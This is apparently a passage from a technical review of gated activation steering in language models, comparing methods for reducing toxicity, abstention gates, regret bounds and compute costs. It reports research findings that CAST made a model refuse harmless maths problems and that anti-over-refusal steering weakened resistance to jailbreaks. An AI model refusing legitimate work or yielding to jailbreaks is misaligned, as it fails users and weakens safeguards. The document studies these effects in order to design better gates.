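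Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared several methods for reducing toxicity. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the least toxic text without raising perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on a general knowledge test by more than 3%.

| Method | Toxicity, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | Toxicity, Qwen 2.5 7B |
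|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, no gate | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

A gate does not guarantee a better result. On Gemma, CAST left three times as much toxicity as the ungated vector did, and MERA beat the ungated vector on only one of the three models. The second and last rows give the fairest comparison because both use the same kind of vector.

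*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a further gate inside CAST or DSAS that works separately on each number in the activation. It excludes numbers that differ too little between wanted and unwanted training text, then shifts each remaining number only if its current value is more likely under the distribution for unwanted text than under the one for wanted text. With the same limits on damage, toxicity in Gemma 3 4B fell from 6.52% without steering to 3.52% with DSAS and to 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together.

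This last step treats wanted and unwanted text as equally common. If a share q of text is unwanted, the gate should shift a number only when:

(likelihood under unwanted text) / (likelihood under wanted text) > (1 − q) / q

The right side is 1 when q is 50% but 99 when q is 1%. A system that handles mostly harmless requests would therefore need a much stricter gate. Fereidouni and colleagues leave the choice of q to future work.

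| Method | Input to the gate | What the gate controls | Basis for the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERA | Predicted error | Size of the shift at each token and layer | Accuracy with and without steering |
| CAST | Similarity to a condition vector | Steering on or off for the rest of the answer | Separation of two kinds of prompt |
| DSAS | Probability of unwanted text | Size of the shift at each token and layer | None, since the probability scales the shift |
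| GAPS | Each number in the activation | Which numbers to shift | Equal likelihood of wanted and unwanted text |

Only MERA sets its cut-off by comparing outcomes with and without steering. The other three assume that steering helps wherever the classifier recognises the unwanted kind of input.

### A gate against weaker steering for everyone

A gate that steers fewer prompts will usually do less damage, but so will steering every prompt more weakly. A fair test compares the two at the same level of damage, as Sadeghi and Becker did when steering models towards "I don't know". They measured damage as the share of correct answers that steering replaced with an abstention, and benefit as the rise in abstentions on uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that the model seldom repeated.

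Their gate is a probe on the last token of the question. The gate turns on steering if the probe's score exceeds the 90th percentile of scores for questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Correct answers lost with the gate | Gain with the gate | Gain without it, at the same cost | Full strength without the gate: gain / correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 2.5% | 29 points | 25 points | 44 points / 7.5% |
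| Qwen | 0.8% | 25 | 12 | 30 points / 3.0% |
| Gemma | 0.6% | 17 | 15 | 18 points / 0.8% |

The gate was better in all three models, but the difference was large only in Qwen. The advantage was about 7 of 180 uncertain errors on LLaMA and about 8 of 328 on Gemma. The estimates of correct answers lost on Gemma are also very imprecise, because they are based on only 4 losses with the gate and 5 with full steering.

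Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker set a harder test, which required the gate to keep at least 80% of the gain from full steering with no more than half of its downside. The gate passed only on Qwen. Another gate, which used the entropy of the first answer token, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, passed only on LLaMA.

The value of each policy depends on how bad it is to lose a correct answer. Let an avoided error be worth 1 and a lost correct answer cost k. For LLaMA's 180 uncertain errors and 845 correct answers, Sadeghi and Becker's percentages give these totals:

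| Policy | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost | Value at k = 1 | Regret against the best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| Steer everything | 80 | 63 | 17 | 26 |
| Probe gate | 52 | 21 | 31 | 12 |
| Entropy gate | 72 | 29 | 43 | 0 |

On these counts, the probe gate is never the best choice for LLaMA. Steering everything is best if k is below about 0.24, the entropy gate is best between about 0.24 and 2.5, and steering nothing is best above that. On Qwen, the probe gate beats the entropy gate at any k, because it avoided more errors (31 against 28) and lost fewer correct answers (4 against 6). These counts leave out the confident errors, few of which responded to steering.

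The experimenters could assess other thresholds without generating new text, because the gated answer to a question is the saved steered answer if the gate flags the question and the saved unsteered answer if not. Researchers can use paired runs in this way to assess any on-off policy, including one based on estimated effects.

### Richer rules need more data

With more covariates, a policy can fit the differences between prompts more closely, but it can also fit more noise. A policy class's flexibility is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. *Policy Learning with New Treatments* (2022) explains that a class with VC dimension v cannot split any set of v + 1 points into treated and untreated in every possible way. The rule "steer if the score is above a cut-off" has dimension 1, while a linear rule on 4,096 activations has dimension 4,097.

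*Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) cites a result by Kitagawa and Tetenov for data with known propensities. The regret of a learned policy, compared with the best policy in its class, is of the order of:

√(VC dimension / number of observations)

By this measure, the linear rule would need about 4,000 times as much data as the single cut-off to get the same bound on regret. These bounds describe the worst case, so a linear rule may do much better in practice, particularly if the analyst penalises complexity. The paper uses doubly robust scores to choose policies when the analyst has to estimate the propensities.

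A bound by Manski, which Opocher sets out, gives actual numbers for policies that divide prompts into groups and steer each group that did better with steering. For right-or-wrong outcomes and 2,000 prompts, half of them steered at random, it gives:

| Number of equal groups | Steered prompts per group | Bound on regret from estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 50 | 6.1 |
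| 200 | 5 | 19.2 |

This counts only the loss from misjudging groups. Using a single group also adds regret because prompts with opposite effects get the same decision. Opocher also describes a compromise by Ishihara and Kurisu, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average. When effects vary moderately between groups, this compromise can have lower worst-case regret than either pooling all the groups or treating each separately.

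Choosing the best of several gates on the same prompts used to evaluate them also overstates how well that gate works, just as choosing the best layer and strength does. The DSAS and GAPS comparisons may have this bias, because each method's reported result is the best from a sweep over strengths.

### Inputs unlike the calibration data

MERA's guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration questions. A gate can fail badly when inputs come from a different source. In *AlphaSteer* (2025), CAST reduced accuracy to 0% on two sets of maths problems for every model tested. On Llama 3.1 8B, most of the maths prompts fell on the harmful side of CAST's threshold, so the model refused to answer them. CAST had rarely refused harmless requests in its original test, but those requests came from the same dataset as its harmless training prompts.

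*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adds a gate for unfamiliar inputs. The gate compares each prompt's activation with those of the training examples used to build the steering vector. Steering keeps its full strength for familiar prompts, weakens beyond a chosen percentile of unfamiliarity, and stops for prompts less familiar than every training example. The gate would have protected the maths problems only if they had measured as unfamiliar. It also doesn't show whether steering would have helped an unfamiliar prompt. An operator can learn that by randomising a small share of steering decisions.

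### When two outcomes conflict

A policy that chooses correctly for one outcome can still worsen another. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then checked for side effects on general abilities, on refusals of harmful requests, and on refusals of harmful requests that begin with a jailbreak, a text designed to get around a model's safeguards.

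The five steering methods tested were all adapted to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Steering with a difference-in-means vector raised Llama 8B's compliance with harmless requests by 8 percentage points, but lowered its safety score by 4 points on plain harmful requests and by 28 points on jailbroken ones. The score on jailbroken requests fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model.

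Relying on an effect model trained only on harmless requests would lead the operator to steer in all these cases. A gate could limit the damage by allowing steering only on requests it classifies as harmless, but a jailbreak may also cause the gate to misclassify a harmful request. The operator also has to decide how many helpful answers are worth one harmful one, which requires knowing the size of both effects, not only their signs.

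### Generating both answers

A system can avoid predicting the effect of steering by generating both the steered and unsteered answers and keeping the better one. If a judge always recognised the better answer, the expected outcome would be E[max(Y(0), Y(1))]. No gate that chooses a single answer in advance can exceed this value.

With an imperfect judge, let C be the share of questions that steering corrects and D the share that it spoils. If the judge picks the right answer with probability q when only one of the two is right, the gain over the unsteered model is:

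gain = q × C − (1 − q) × D

Liu's matched vector corrected the answers to 142 of 1,273 medical questions and made 144 correct answers wrong. A perfect judge choosing between the steered and unsteered answers would have raised accuracy by 11.2 points. If the judge picked the correct answer 70% of the time when only one was correct (q = 0.7), the gain would be 4.4 points, and at q = 0.5 it would vanish. Some of the gain would come from having two attempts, since two unsteered answers often differ as well. The method should therefore be compared with a system that generates two unsteered answers and uses the same judge.

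The main drawback of generating both answers is the extra computation. The DSAS gate takes 2d + 2 arithmetic operations per token and layer, where d is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations and 32 layers, this is about 262,000 operations per token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations to produce the token, so the gate adds less than 0.002%. Generating both answers adds 100%, plus the computation for the judge. At q = 0.7, each additional right answer to the medical questions would take about 23 extra generated answers. The user would also have to wait for both answers to finish before seeing either.

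A mixed policy would generate only one answer when the estimated effect τ(x) is clearly positive or negative. It would generate both the steered and unsteered answers when τ(x) is close to zero, either because steering rarely matters or because large gains and losses cancel. If a tenth of prompts need both, the system generates an average of 1.1 answers per prompt instead of 2. The operator can also score each pair of answers and use the results to improve the estimates near zero.
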